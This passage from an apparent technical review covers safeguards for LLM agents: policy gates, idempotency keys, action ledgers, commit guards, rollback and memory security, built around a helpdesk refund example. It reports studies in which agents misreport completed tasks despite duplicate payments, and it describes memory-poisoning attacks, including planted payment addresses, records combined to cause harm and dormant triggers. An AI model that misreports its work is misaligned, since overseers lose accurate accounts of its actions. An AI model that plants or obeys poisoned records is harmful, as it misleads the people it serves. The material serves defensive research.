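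Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a check rejected something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the checks handled it correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without them in at most 1 of 16. GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the lower end of the interval for that gain is 0.4 points, and the team did not repeat the test.

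These are good results for such simple code, although an agent that refused every request might score up to 48% on the same benchmark. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation check, which was accurate, with nearly all of the gain, but their test of removing one check at a time doesn't establish this. Success fell by only 2 points when the cancellation check was removed, and rose by 3 or 4 points when any one of the other three was removed. The baggage check was wrong 95% of the time, so developers should audit each check separately before using it.

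The checks did not help everywhere:

- **Retail tasks.** Retail tools already reject many forbidden calls, so there was little left to prevent. Success went from 40 to 37 of 64 runs, mainly because an error in one check blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted.
- **A general function-calling benchmark, BFCL.** The check never rejected anything in 200 tasks.
- **Retry loops.** In one airline task, GPT-4o mini kept running into the same rejection and failed all five attempts.
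- **A stronger model.** GPT-5.2 did worse on three tasks in which a check had intervened.

The researchers also tested the checks on the same tasks they had used to write them. The gain was 30 points on eight tasks chosen because they had many violations, so a company should measure the effect on its ordinary traffic instead of on known failures.

### Sending a proposal back for revision

*Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, a gate that combines such code with a decision model, which gives probabilities for the answers to fixed questions instead of writing text. Before deployment, a language model turns the policy into Python checks and yes-or-no questions, such as whether the customer asked for the cancellation. When the agent proposes a change, the code checks the records, and the decision model answers the questions that depend on the conversation. JevAct counts an answer as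 "no" only if the probability of "yes" is at most 5%.

If a proposal fails, JevAct discards it, sends the agent the reason and requests another. After two rejected proposals, the next one goes ahead without a check. This prevents an endless loop, but an agent that keeps trying can still carry out a forbidden call. The Python checks of Reddy and colleagues instead keep rejecting the call.

The share of airline tasks completed in all three runs rose for four of six agents and fell for two. GPT-4.1 went from 36% to 46%, while gpt-oss-20b went from 48% to 44%. In a single-run test with GPT-4.1, success was 50% without the gate, 68% with the code alone, 57% with the decision model alone and 72% with both. Asking GPT-4.1 to reconsider every change, right or wrong, did not improve success. For gpt-oss-120b, however, the same request helped as much as the full gate, so its gain may come simply from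 having a second chance.

All eight agents improved on telecom tasks, by an average of 17 points. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. In this domain JevAct also checks whether the agent is giving up too early and, if so, sends it back with a list of troubleshooting steps it hasn't tried. This check probably accounts for a large part of the gain, but the experiment didn't isolate its effect. When gpt-oss-120b played the customer instead of GPT-4.1, the improvement disappeared (−1.8 points, 95% confidence interval −7.9 to 4.4), so the original gain is weak evidence that JevAct would help with real customers.

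### When blocking helps and when it hurts

A simple calculation helps to explain the mixed results. Suppose the gate correctly blocks a ruinous change in a share $v$ of runs, and the agent goes on to succeed in a share $r$ of those. Suppose it also wrongly blocks a call in a share $f$ of runs that would have succeeded, and a share $\ell$ of those then fail. The change in the success rate is

$$\Delta = v\,r - f\,\ell.$$

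If the helpdesk's gate stops a wrong refund in 10% of runs and the agent recovers in half of them, success rises by 5 points. If the gate also interrupts 4% of good runs and half of those fail, that lowers success by 2 points, leaving a net gain of 3. If the agent recovers from only a fifth of the correct blocks, the net gain is zero. The shop may still want the gate, because it prevents wrong refunds whether or not the agent recovers.

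Recovery is easiest when the agent should refuse the customer's request, because it only has to stop and explain. This helps explain the large gains on airline tasks. When the request is valid but the agent has skipped a step, it must work out what is missing and try again.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) measured how a gate affects task success, using five Qwen models on airline, retail and telecom tasks. Without a gate, the agents succeeded in 72.7% of runs. With a gate that only reported that a call had not run, success fell significantly, to 68.9%. When the gate also named the broken rule and gave a hint, success was 70.9%, which is not significantly different from having no gate.

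This gate could bring little gain because $v$ was probably only about 2%. A replay of the unguarded runs found 33 forbidden changes in 28 of 1,390 runs. Feedback did reduce pointless retries, and blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. The share of blocked actions that agents later carried out properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Some of the other blocked actions should never have happened at all, but the low share suggests that agents often fail to find the permitted route even with a hint. The helpdesk's gate should therefore return "check the order before refunding it" instead of "call denied", and pass the case to a person after a few failed attempts.

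### Would the gains hold under a vague policy?

The benchmark policies are unusually complete, and a database holds most of the facts they depend on. None of these experiments used a deliberately vague policy, but Yu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about the effect of ambiguity. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge 159 sampled changes against the clauses in their hand-written rules, and it disagreed with the rules on 77. In 30 cases the model got a fact wrong, and in 43 the disagreement was about what the policy meant. Most of these 43 were about whether one "yes" from the customer can cover several changes or each change needs its own. The sample included many suspected violations, so the disagreement rate would be lower on ordinary calls.

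The results depend on how the policy is read. The unguarded agent broke the policy in 66.3% of its airline changes if each change needs its own "yes", but in 36.8% if one "yes" can cover several. On retail tasks, the gate raised the share of runs that succeeded without a violation by 6.8 percentage points under the stricter reading and by only 0.7 under the looser one.

Some errors also lie outside the policy. Among 260 labelled airline calls from *Think Before You Act*, 42 of the 101 wrong calls failed none of the compiled questions, because the questions covered the policy but not the customer's request. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes a related gap, in which every step passes its own check but the workflow breaks the policy. The helpdesk's rule that a person must approve refunds above $200 doesn't specify whether two $150 refunds on one order need approval.

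The gains are therefore likely to carry over to clauses about recorded facts, such as an order's value or status, if the tools don't already enforce them. The gains are much less certain for a clause such as "be generous with loyal customers". A compiled rule would fix one meaning, while an LLM verifier might apply a different one each time. Before compiling such a clause, the shop could ask two experienced employees to separately judge the same 50 recorded refunds. If they often disagree, the shop should rewrite the clause or leave those decisions to a person.

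## Preventing lost, repeated and outdated actions

A $60 refund can go wrong even if the mediator was right to approve it. The payment service may pay the customer, but its reply may get lost. The agent's process may crash after the payment but before the shop records it. A colleague may refund the same order after the agent has read it but before the agent's request arrives.

### A refund whose confirmation never arrives

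Suppose the helpdesk agent requests the refund and receives a timeout. The request may never have run, it may still be running, or the service may have paid and the reply got lost. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases. The table, adapted from Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, shows how many $60 refunds the customer ends up with:

| Agent's next step | Request never ran | Still running | Already paid |
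|---|---|---|---|
| Retry as a new request | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Report success and stop | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave the case open | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with the original idempotency key | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent without such a key can look up the order before it retries, but this helps only if the payment is already visible. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models in 25,930 runs with simulated services such as billing and email. Frontier models told to perform each action exactly once usually checked before retrying, and repeated an action in 0.5% of runs where the reply was lost. When the request was still running, the lookup found nothing and they repeated the action in 56% of runs. When the network delivered one request twice, 74% of runs ended with a duplicate, because no error prompted the agent to check. Across the eight models with complete results, agents reported the task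 complete in 90% of runs that contained a duplicate.

Li also proves that checking alone can't solve the problem. Suppose that whenever a request never ran, the agent finishes the task within time $T$ by sending it again. Let $\lambda$ be the time a payment takes to appear in lookups. If the original request is in fact still running and completes after a delay

$$\delta > T + \lambda,$$

the agent sees exactly the same evidence, sends the request again and pays twice.

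Waiting longer works if the service guarantees a maximum delay. When every late request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking got 99% of runs exactly right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a one-hour wait got only 84% right, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes.

### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is idempotent, but repeating a $60 refund pays the customer again. An idempotency key makes the refund safe to retry. The harness attaches a unique key to the refund request, and the payment service stores the key with the outcome. If a request with the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored outcome without paying again.

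When Li let every non-idempotent action accept a key, agents attached one in 98% of runs with faults, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused a late request's original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when agents sent the first request without a key or changed the key on retry.

The harness should therefore create one key for each intended refund and reuse it, instead of leaving this to the model. Liu and colleagues tested how well models choose keys. GPT-5.6 Luna used the valid key in all 40 decisions when the prompt contained no other key, but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt also listed an invalid one as a "Candidate recovery key". Two stronger models in the same family chose correctly every time.

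A key also protects the shop only if the payment service recognises it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran two small Llama models on 12 workflows and dropped the reply after the action had taken effect. With simple retries, 53.3% of runs produced a duplicate. Attaching keys to every state-changing call lowered this only to 45.4%, because just three of the 12 services checked them. Those three produced no duplicates. Even when a request includes a key, the developer has to test that the service acts on it.

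Services also delete keys after a while. According to *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026), a draft internet standard for idempotency keys lets each server set how long it keeps them. If the payment service keeps keys for 24 hours and the shop's queue retries Friday's failed requests on Monday, the service will treat the refund as new. The shop's longest possible retry delay must therefore be shorter than the key's lifetime.

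Even with a working key, the shop can lose track of a payment. If the agent's process crashes after the payment and nobody retries, the customer has the money, but the order still looks unpaid and nobody sends the reply.

### The action ledger and reconciliation

A durable action ledger is a record on disk of each intended action and its progress, which survives a crash. For the refund, the harness would:

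1. write down the order, the amount and the key before sending anything;
2. mark the refund as in flight and send the request;
3. mark it as completed when the confirmation arrives.

After a crash between the second and third steps, the harness can identify the in-flight refund to investigate, but it can't determine whether the customer has the money. In the experiment by Sah and colleagues, a local journal that couldn't query the services barely reduced duplicates, which occurred in 51.7% of runs.

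Reconciliation means comparing the ledger with the payment service's own records. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a checker with three possible answers. If the checker finds the complete effect, the harness marks the action as done. If the effect is definitely absent, the harness sends the request again with the same key. If the checker can't tell, the harness waits and checks again. The checker must also compare the amount and the order, because a record may exist but be incomplete.

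Reconciliation is less effective when a service can't report whether a request is still running. Li tested a similar verify-before-retry wrapper without automatic keys. It left Claude Opus 5.5 at 77% exactly-once success and raised the weakest of four models only from 59% to 62%. If the payment service can't give a definite answer, the shop should keep the refund open and pass it to a person.

### Testing the safeguards together

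*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) measured what these safeguards contribute in a single runtime. Xu captured 96 model responses to 24 constructed cases and replayed them under every configuration, so differences between configurations couldn't come from the model. The responses were requests to a test service to add an alert, create or update a ticket, or change a case's status. A separate database recorded what the service did.

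The study injected ten classes of fault, including invalid authorisation, crashes at different points, lost replies, repeated requests, and failures to save or protect the evidence of an action. It ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. The counts of repeated effects were identical on both:

| Configuration | Repeated effects after a crash or a replayed request | Operations per second on Linux |
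|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 117 of 200 | 319 |
| Rejects invalid authorisation | 117 of 200 | 319 |
| Also keeps a durable authorisation record and a log | 117 of 200 | 163 |
| Full runtime | 0 of 200 | 42 |

The full runtime adds an action ledger, idempotency keys that the service honours, reconciliation and tamper-evident records. It produced far fewer repeated effects than the simpler configurations, as expected, since none of them could recognise a repeated request. An ordinary log brought no improvement.

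Tests that removed parts of the full runtime were more informative. Without reconciliation there were still no repeated effects, but the runtime couldn't determine what had happened in any of the 100 known cases where the process crashed after the effect. The full runtime resolved all 100. Preventing a second refund therefore needs a different mechanism from finding out whether the first one happened. Without the ledger and its related functions, all 170 effects in the relevant trials lacked a final entry in the runtime's records, and successful recoveries fell from 300 of 300 to 200 of 300.

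The full runtime processed about one-seventh as many operations per second as the unprotected one. Even at the three operations per second that Xu measured on Windows, the runtime would handle 10,000 helpdesk refunds in under an hour, and the model's responses would probably take much longer. A more serious problem is that when the runtime couldn't save its evidence, it did not mark the action as completed, and 75 of 100 such trials were left unresolved. The shop has to decide in advance whether a full disk should stop refunds.

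Each trial ran on a single machine, against a small database service that Xu controlled and that handled keys correctly. The 200 trials reused a few constructed cases, and both platforms received the same inputs. The results are good evidence of what each mechanism does, but not of how often a real payment service would cause duplicates.

In a follow-up test with lost and delayed replies, each simpler configuration produced repeated effects in 66 of 100 trials. None of these were changes to a case's status, because the service allowed that change only if the case was still in the expected earlier state, so the second request failed. This kind of check can also stop an action that has become wrong for other reasons.

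### Checking for changes at the moment of writing

Suppose the agent reads that the kettle order has $60 left to refund. Before it acts, a colleague either refunds the order or adds a note about the packaging. Both change the record, but only the colleague's refund makes the agent's refund wrong. A commit guard is a check that runs when the action takes effect and blocks it if the situation has changed. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared three kinds:

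| Change since the agent read the order | Guard on any change | Guard on the record's version | Guard on the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague refunds the order | Block | Block | Block |
| A colleague adds a note to the order | Block | Block | Allow |
| Somebody updates unrelated data | Block | Allow | Allow |

The first guard blocks the action if anything in the system has changed. The second compares the record's version number, which goes up with every edit. The third checks the facts that make the action safe, such as "at least $60 is refundable".

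Zheng and colleagues tested the guards on 16 infrastructure operations, such as restarting jobs and granting access. In a simulator, they replayed 3,456 proposals from three small open-weight models. They also ran 3,520 scripted decisions per guard on PostgreSQL, a widely used database, with changes timed to arrive just before the write:

| Guard | Unsafe writes, PostgreSQL | Harmless changes that caused a block, PostgreSQL | Safe completions, PostgreSQL | Safe completions, simulator |
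|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 56.2% |
| Any change | 0% | 100% | 29.0% | 34.1% |
| Record's version | 0% | 80% | 38.1% | 41.7% |
| Condition | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 73.3% |

Without a guard, 39.3% of the simulator's decisions were unsafe. Neither this figure nor the 45.5% is a rate to expect in real use, because the researchers chose the mix of harmful and harmless changes. In another test, 16 programs changed records at random times while agents worked. Unguarded writes were unsafe on 66.0% of attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless, and on 38.5% when half were. To find its own rate, the shop would have to count such collisions in its logs.

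When 70% of the changes were harmless, agents safely completed only 3.5% of attempts with the guard that blocks on any change, compared with 33.5% with the version guard and 77.8% with the condition guard. The condition guard's median check took less than a millisecond.

The check and the write have to happen as one step. An ordinary program that read and checked the record, then wrote to it separately, was as unsafe as one with no guard when a change was inserted between the read and the write. For a refund, the shop could reserve the $60 with a conditional database update and, only if that succeeds, call the payment service with an idempotency key.

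Developers also need to take the version number from the harness's log of what the agent read. When the guard instead used the number in the model's proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. Some models often miscopied the number, and the wrong number sometimes matched the record's new version.

The condition guard misses hazards that its written conditions don't cover. Zheng and colleagues tested five such hazards, including deleting a file that another job had just started to use. The condition guard allowed all five, while the version guard blocked the three that changed the record itself. A shop could reasonably use the stricter version guard for large refunds, where an unnecessary second check does little harm, and the condition guard for routine ones.

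The message an agent receives after a block also affects whether it retries the unsafe action. Agents retried it after 48.2% of blocks when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the record. This fell to 1.6% when the message included the failed condition and its current value.

### Compensation, transactions and rollback

If the shop has already paid twice, it can ask the customer to return $60, but the customer may refuse or may have already spent the money. This is compensation, a new action that offsets an earlier one. Some systems use a pattern called a saga, which *POLAR* (2026) describes. They prepare a compensating action for every step of a workflow and run these actions in reverse order if a later step fails. Compensating actions can also fail or run twice, so they need their own keys and ledger entries.

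Compensation differs from restoring the earlier state. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration: a complete record of the earlier state, permission to write it back, and no outsider having seen or acted on the change. A sent email fails the last requirement. The paper's draft ratings put 115 of 536 MCP tools in the least reversible class. That count is uncertain, because a reviewer working with AI suggestions agreed with only 75 of 148 sampled ratings and, where they disagreed, usually judged the tool harder to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi also found that restoring an old copy of a file can erase a colleague's later work.

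*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tries to delay the point after which the earlier state can't be restored. It treats a whole task as one transaction. File changes go into a private copy, and outgoing messages and requests wait in an outbox. At the end, Cordon checks the whole task, including which data influenced which message. It then either applies the changes and releases the outbox, or discards everything.

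The Cordon team wrote 45 workflows in which the danger depended on the combination of steps, such as reading a log that contained a password-like key and then basing a message on it. Cordon stopped all 45 before any harmful effect, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14. The workflows suit Cordon's design, so the difference would probably be smaller on others. In 15 trials of scripted failures, Cordon's median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could continue every time. When every request was approved, the average task took 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval, instead of 25.6.

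Cordon can't take back a payment or message after releasing it. If the system crashes after sending one, it resends the payment or message only if it has evidence that the first attempt didn't complete. Otherwise, it leaves a record for audit or compensation. An outbox also makes refunds awkward, because the agent has to write its reply before the payment service has responded. The shop would need to hold the reply until the refund succeeds.

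Rollback can even cause the duplicate actions it is meant to repair. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets coding agents return to an earlier point by restoring both their context and their files. This raised GPT-5.4's success rate on 82 engineering tasks from 62.2% to 87.8%. Restoring the context but not the files lowered it to 43.9%, well below the rate without rewinding. The same mismatch can occur with outside services, because AgentRewind can't undo requests to them. If an agent returns to a point before it issued a refund, its context no longer contains the payment but the customer still has the money, so the agent may pay the refund again.

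As *ACRFence* (2026) describes, the model will probably write the payment request again after the restore, with a different reference number, and the bank will accept it as a new transaction. The shop should therefore keep its action ledger where a rollback cannot revert it, and the harness should check the ledger before resending any payment.

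## Testing and guarding what the agent remembers

The harness writes the action ledger, so the ledger is a fairly reliable account of past refunds. Agent memory is less reliable because a model usually decides what to save and how to word it, often from text that customers wrote.

### The life of a memory

The table follows a helpdesk note from the moment the agent saves it. Its stages are adapted from the life cycle that *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses to organise research on memory attacks and defences.

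| Stage | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Write | The agent saves a fact from an email or a tool result | The fact is false, or somebody planted it |
| Store | The memory system shortens and merges notes | "The customer thinks the parcel is lost" becomes "the parcel is lost" |
| Retrieve | A search picks notes that match the new request | The search misses the right note or returns another customer's |
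| Use | The model acts on the notes in its context | The agent applies a correct note to the wrong order |
| Update | A new fact replaces an old one | The agent keeps using the old address |
| Revoke | The shop withdraws a rule or permission | The agent still follows it |

The storage fault can occur without an attacker. Lin and colleagues describe a test called PASB, in which a user makes a claim in one session and the researchers question the agent in a new one. Some of the stored notes expressed the claim more confidently than the user had. When the researchers edited those notes, the agents relied on the claim less.

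Some failures need more than one record. Suppose the helpdesk's memory contains two notes:

- "Refund kettles from the March batch without asking for a photo." The shop's manager added this rule after finding a defect.
- "This customer's kettle is from the March batch." The agent saved this from the customer's email.

Each note is harmless alone. The first is a sensible rule, and the second records what a customer wrote. If the agent retrieves both, it pays out $60 on the customer's word alone. A check that examines one note at a time would accept both. The shop could prevent the error with a contract that requires the batch number to come from the order record.

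### Correct records used wrongly

*When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* presents U-Fuzz, a perturbation search for cases where the stored facts are right but the agent misuses them. It starts with a saved memory and a question whose answer is known, then changes one of the two:

| Change | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Reword the question | The same answer, from a valid record |
| Ask about another person, item or date in memory | The answer for the new target |
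| Ask about something that isn't in memory | No factual answer |
| Update a record | The new value ranks above the old one |
| Delete a record | The agent no longer retrieves or uses it |
| Change an unrelated record | The same answer |

U-Fuzz keeps the changes that reach new records or bring up new combinations of records, and builds the next round of tests on them. The researchers compared it with four simpler search methods on four memory systems. Each method had 8,000 runs on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations. The table gives the number of distinct failures, averaged over three repeats:

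| Memory system | Best simpler method | U-Fuzz, question changes only | U-Fuzz, memory changes only | U-Fuzz, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 27.7 | 33.0 | 27.0 | 45.3 |
| A-Mem | 35.7 | 57.0 | 48.3 | 73.3 |
| Graphiti | 30.3 | 39.7 | 51.3 | 62.0 |
| MemOS | 30.0 | 41.3 | 27.3 | 53.7 |

Tests that reach every record once can still miss failures. On Mem0, a method that only looked for unread records reached 59% of records and U-Fuzz reached 62%, but U-Fuzz found 64% more failures. Graphiti, which stores facts as a linked graph, was the only system where changing the memory exposed more failures than changing the question, so developers should test both kinds of change.

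These are counts of distinct failures, not failure rates, and they include some that no customer would notice. For example, U-Fuzz counts a failure when an old value ranks above the new one, even if the agent answers correctly.

U-Fuzz also found more failures than two simpler methods when it had no access to the retrieved records. However, its results no longer showed whether the agent had retrieved the wrong record or misused the right one. The shop could find out by checking the retrieved records it already stores for replay.

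### When the validity marks are wrong

Many memory systems preserve history by keeping old records and marking them as superseded. *Governance-State Corruption in Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls such marks governance state and tests what happens when they are wrong but the text of every record stays the same.

Each test has a clean version, a corrupted version and a version with the correct marks restored. The researchers corrupted the marks in four ways: they removed a mark, marked an outdated record as current, reversed a mark, or marked two incompatible records as current. In one case, a user asked for the week's to-do items, and memory held two. When one item's marks were missing, the memory system withheld that item, and an automatic scorer judged all six models' answers wrong. When the marks were restored, the scorer judged all six answers right.

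The study tested models from six providers on 731 tasks, using 2,080 matched pairs of clean and corrupted versions. In 96.25% of the pairs, corruption changed the records that reached the model. Restoring the marks brought back the right records every time.

To measure the effect on answers more carefully, Liu and colleagues selected 300 sets of clean, corrupted and restored answers from two benchmarks. They could score 298 of the sets:

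| Benchmark and measure | Clean | Corrupted | Restored | Loss from corruption (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval, correct answers | 70.9% | 30.4% | 69.6% | 40.54 points (30.32 to 50.71) |
| Memora, average score | 67.1% | 36.5% | 62.7% | 30.60 points (23.31 to 37.69) |

The two losses are on different scales. LongMemEval scores each answer as right or wrong, so about 41 fewer answers per 100 were correct. Memora gives partial credit for including what the agent should remember and leaving out what it should have forgotten. Its average score fell by 30.60 points, but many of the affected answers may have been only partly wrong.

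Neither figure describes all 2,080 pairs, because the 300 sets were not a random sample. The team used a simpler scorer on the full collection and found an average loss of 27.55 points. That scorer agreed with more careful judgements on only 60 of 96 LongMemEval answers, so the 27.55-point figure is less reliable.

Variation between runs is unlikely to explain such large losses. When the team reran 30 clean LongMemEval questions, nine verdicts changed, but in both directions, so the average moved by only 3.3 points.

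The losses are not very surprising, since corruption often hid the record with the answer or supplied an outdated one. The study shows how strongly answers depend on the marks, but it doesn't measure how often they go wrong in practice. The restoration also used the benchmarks' own record of what was valid, which a shop wouldn't have.

### Revoked rules that the agent still follows

A correct mark doesn't help if the memory system doesn't use it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) loaded five memory systems with an old rule that permitted a risky action and a new rule that banned it. For example, the old rule might let one reviewer approve a software release. They then asked an ordinary question, and an agent chose between a safe and an unsafe action. The study used nine scenarios and nine models, with ten trials for each combination.

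In the main test, the researchers made sure the old rule was marked as revoked wherever the system could store such a mark. Two systems still returned it, Graphiti by default and mem0 after the researchers switched off its default filter. Both ranked the revoked rule above its replacement in every scenario. Agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%), but in none when a filter withheld revoked records.

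The agents received only the text of the two rules, so they couldn't tell which one had been revoked. This helps explain why an instruction to disregard outdated rules lowered the rate only to 37.2%. The rate ranged from 15.0% to 60.0% across models, and more capable models were not consistently safer.

Agents took the unsafe action in 12.9% of trials when the system prompt also prohibited it, and in 81.0% when it didn't. The two groups had different scenarios, so the prohibition may explain only part of this gap.

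A second agent that reads the same memory is a poor safeguard. Shen and colleagues asked a reviewing agent on Graphiti which action the policy required, without showing it the first agent's task or proposal. Of the 354 runs in which the first agent had chosen the unsafe action, the reviewer also chose it in 341 (96.3%).

### Planted records

Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, studied records that somebody plants through ordinary channels, such as a user's message, a tool result or a message from another agent. Their benchmark has three levels:

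- **Level 1:** one record is harmful by itself, such as a false payment address.
- **Level 2:** several plausible records cause harm when the agent retrieves them together, as in the March-batch example.
- **Level 3:** a record has no effect until a particular task comes up, such as a month-end report.

The researchers ran 1,227 hand-checked cases on ten models and three kinds of memory store. The table shows how often the agent's later behaviour followed the planted content:

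| Defence | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% |
| Consistency check before writing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% |
| LLM judge before writing | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% |
| Preference for reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% |
| Combination of write and retrieval defences | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% |

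Write-time checks still help at levels 2 and 3, although they are clearly weaker there and Gao and colleagues conclude that they have a structural blind spot. The consistency check removed 89% of the corruption at level 1, 56% at level 2 and 64% at level 3. The preference for reliable sources helped mainly at level 2, where an attack usually fails unless the agent retrieves several planted records at once.

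Tool results and messages from other agents caused more corruption than user messages did, so the shop shouldn't trust a record just because it arrived through a tool.

With the combined defence, accuracy on tasks without planted records fell only from 94.4% to 93.8%. But those tasks were not designed to test whether the defence still accepts a genuine change to a stored fact.

### Accepting updates while refusing planted records

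Suppose an email contains the line "Send future parcels to 14 Mill Lane." The agent should save the new address if the customer has moved, but not if the line comes from pasted text that somebody else wrote. Neither a system that saves every new address nor one that never changes a stored address will handle both cases correctly.

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Accept Changes, Reject Attacks*, tested both abilities together. They studied memory managers, the models that decide what to write and which records to pass to the agent. Their measure, evidence-conditioned accuracy (ECA), scores each answer as

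$$\text{ECA} = \mathbf{1}[\text{the answer is correct}] \times \mathbf{1}[C \subseteq M],$$

where $M$ is the set of records that the manager passes to the agent. $C$ is the set of records that the answer needs, all up to date and free of planted content. If memory doesn't contain such a set, the score is 0. When the agent is asked for the delivery address, it scores 1 only if it gives Mill Lane and received the updated record. A correct answer based on the wrong records scores 0.

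On questions about changed facts, Mem0 answered correctly 48.6% of the time, but its ECA was only 7.0%.

Zhao and colleagues call one manager more robust than another if its ECA is at least as high for ordinary inputs, changed facts and attacks, and higher for at least one of them. They ran every manager on the same small model, Qwen3-4B:

| Memory manager | ECA, ordinary inputs | ECA, changed facts | ECA, attacks |
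|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 40.6% | 9.0% | 5.0% |
| Mem0 | 42.4% | 7.0% | 2.1% |
| A-Mem | 50.3% | 11.2% | 0.0% |
| A-MemGuard, a defence against planted records | 33.3% | 11.2% or less | 21.3% |
| Fine-tuned model | 57.3% | 28.5% | 34.0% |

Each of the three existing systems did worse than the untuned model in at least one column, so none was more robust. A-MemGuard discards records that look inconsistent. This protects against attacks, where it scored about four times as high as the untuned model, but it also removes valid records. Mem0's and A-Mem's losses on attacks are too small to mean much, since the test had only 47 attacked inputs and a single input accounts for 2.1%.

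The researchers fine-tuned their own manager on 400 artificial conversations, all built by inserting changes and attacks into one real benchmark conversation. It improved in every category, but planted records still reached the agent for 59.6% of the attacked inputs, down from 92.2%. The test data came from the same process as the training data, which may have helped, but the manager also beat the untuned model on eight benchmarks, five of which were not used in its training. On one of these, where new facts simply replace old ones, Mem0 did better, with an ECA of 76% compared with the manager's 28%.

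### Limiting what a record can authorise

Some planted records will get through, so the shop can also limit their effects. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes origin-bound authority, which extends data-origin rules to memory that lasts across sessions. The memory system labels each record by the channel it arrived through, regardless of its wording. Records from an authenticated user or a trusted tool can support actions. The agent's own notes can inform its answers. Outside text, such as a web page or a customer's email, can't support an action by itself.

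A summary inherits the lowest trust level among its sources. An agent's note summarizing an email, for example, still counts as outside text. Before a payment or another consequential action, the mediator checks where the key value, such as the recipient, came from. If it came from outside text, the action needs confirmation from two independent trusted sources or a person's approval of that exact action. The helpdesk could automatically send a refund to the account in the order record, but a refund to a new account named in an email would need that confirmation or approval.

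Louck tested the rule with eight models on attacks that disguised a record's origin, for example by passing it through the agent's own summary. Agents without a defence carried out the harmful action in 68% of runs. Judging records by their content didn't lower this rate, and tracking the links between records lowered it only to 47%. With origin-bound authority, no attack succeeded, and the agents could still perform every legitimate action that had been confirmed. In a separate test, removing the confirmation route reduced success on ordinary tasks from 96% to 77%.

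The perfect result partly follows from the test's design. Every record had the correct origin label, and Louck acknowledges that the guarantee depends on this. The confirming sources must also be independent. When Louck compromised two sources that shared an upstream system, 67% of attacks succeeded against a monitor that only counted sources, and none succeeded against one that checked for shared systems. The rule still fails if an attacker controls two independent sources.

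The rule checks where an action's values came from, but not why the agent chose the action. In the March-batch example, the amount and recipient come from the order record, so the mediator would probably allow the refund. The shop would still need its contract on the batch number.

### Checking validity when the agent reads and acts

The filter for revoked records works only if the memory system has marked them as revoked. When Shen and colleagues described the rule change in ordinary text, Graphiti marked the old rule as revoked in four of nine scenarios and Zep in six. The other three systems never marked it. Zep doesn't expose the mark to the application, so the application can't filter on it.

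Shen and colleagues therefore built a guard that withholds marked records and also looks for retrieved records that contradict each other. It withholds the older record if it can establish which one that is. Otherwise it keeps both and reports the conflict. Comparing texts is a poor substitute for a reliable mark. On Zep, the guard reduced unsafe actions only from 364 to 315 of 810 trials, and across all the tests with ordinary text, it also withheld 22 of 132 current records.

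A revoked rule can also keep affecting behavior through an agent's record of its own decision. For example, an agent might follow an old rule and save the note "Refund approved, no photo needed." The note has no revocation mark, so the filter lets it through. With such decisions stored directly in Graphiti, the next agent took the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs despite the filter. Graphiti's normal writing process kept only 12% of these notes, which lowered the rate of unsafe actions to 7.5%.

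Revoking a rule should therefore include finding the notes that depend on it. Lin and colleagues describe a study of skills that an agent had learned from earlier skills. Removing only the harmful originals recovered little of the lost performance, but removing everything derived from them as well recovered more. To find dependent notes, the shop needs links from each note to its sources.

A mediator can also fail if it doesn't check whether a permission is still valid. In another test by Shen and colleagues, agents used a dangerous tool in 62 of 360 runs without a defence, and in just as many with a guardrail that blocked certain shell commands. Filtering out revoked records reduced this to 8 runs. The guardrail checked only the command, not the permission behind it, so the result is weak evidence about stricter mediators. The helpdesk's mediator should read the current refund rule from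 the shop's policy system and never rely on the agent's memory of it.

Often the simplest control is to reread the original records. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) used two small models to compare rereading with repairing memory after a hospital record changed. After a document was revoked, no method listed its drug in 288 attempts. Every method had removed the document or the facts derived from it, so the result confirms that the removal worked but doesn't show which method is safer.

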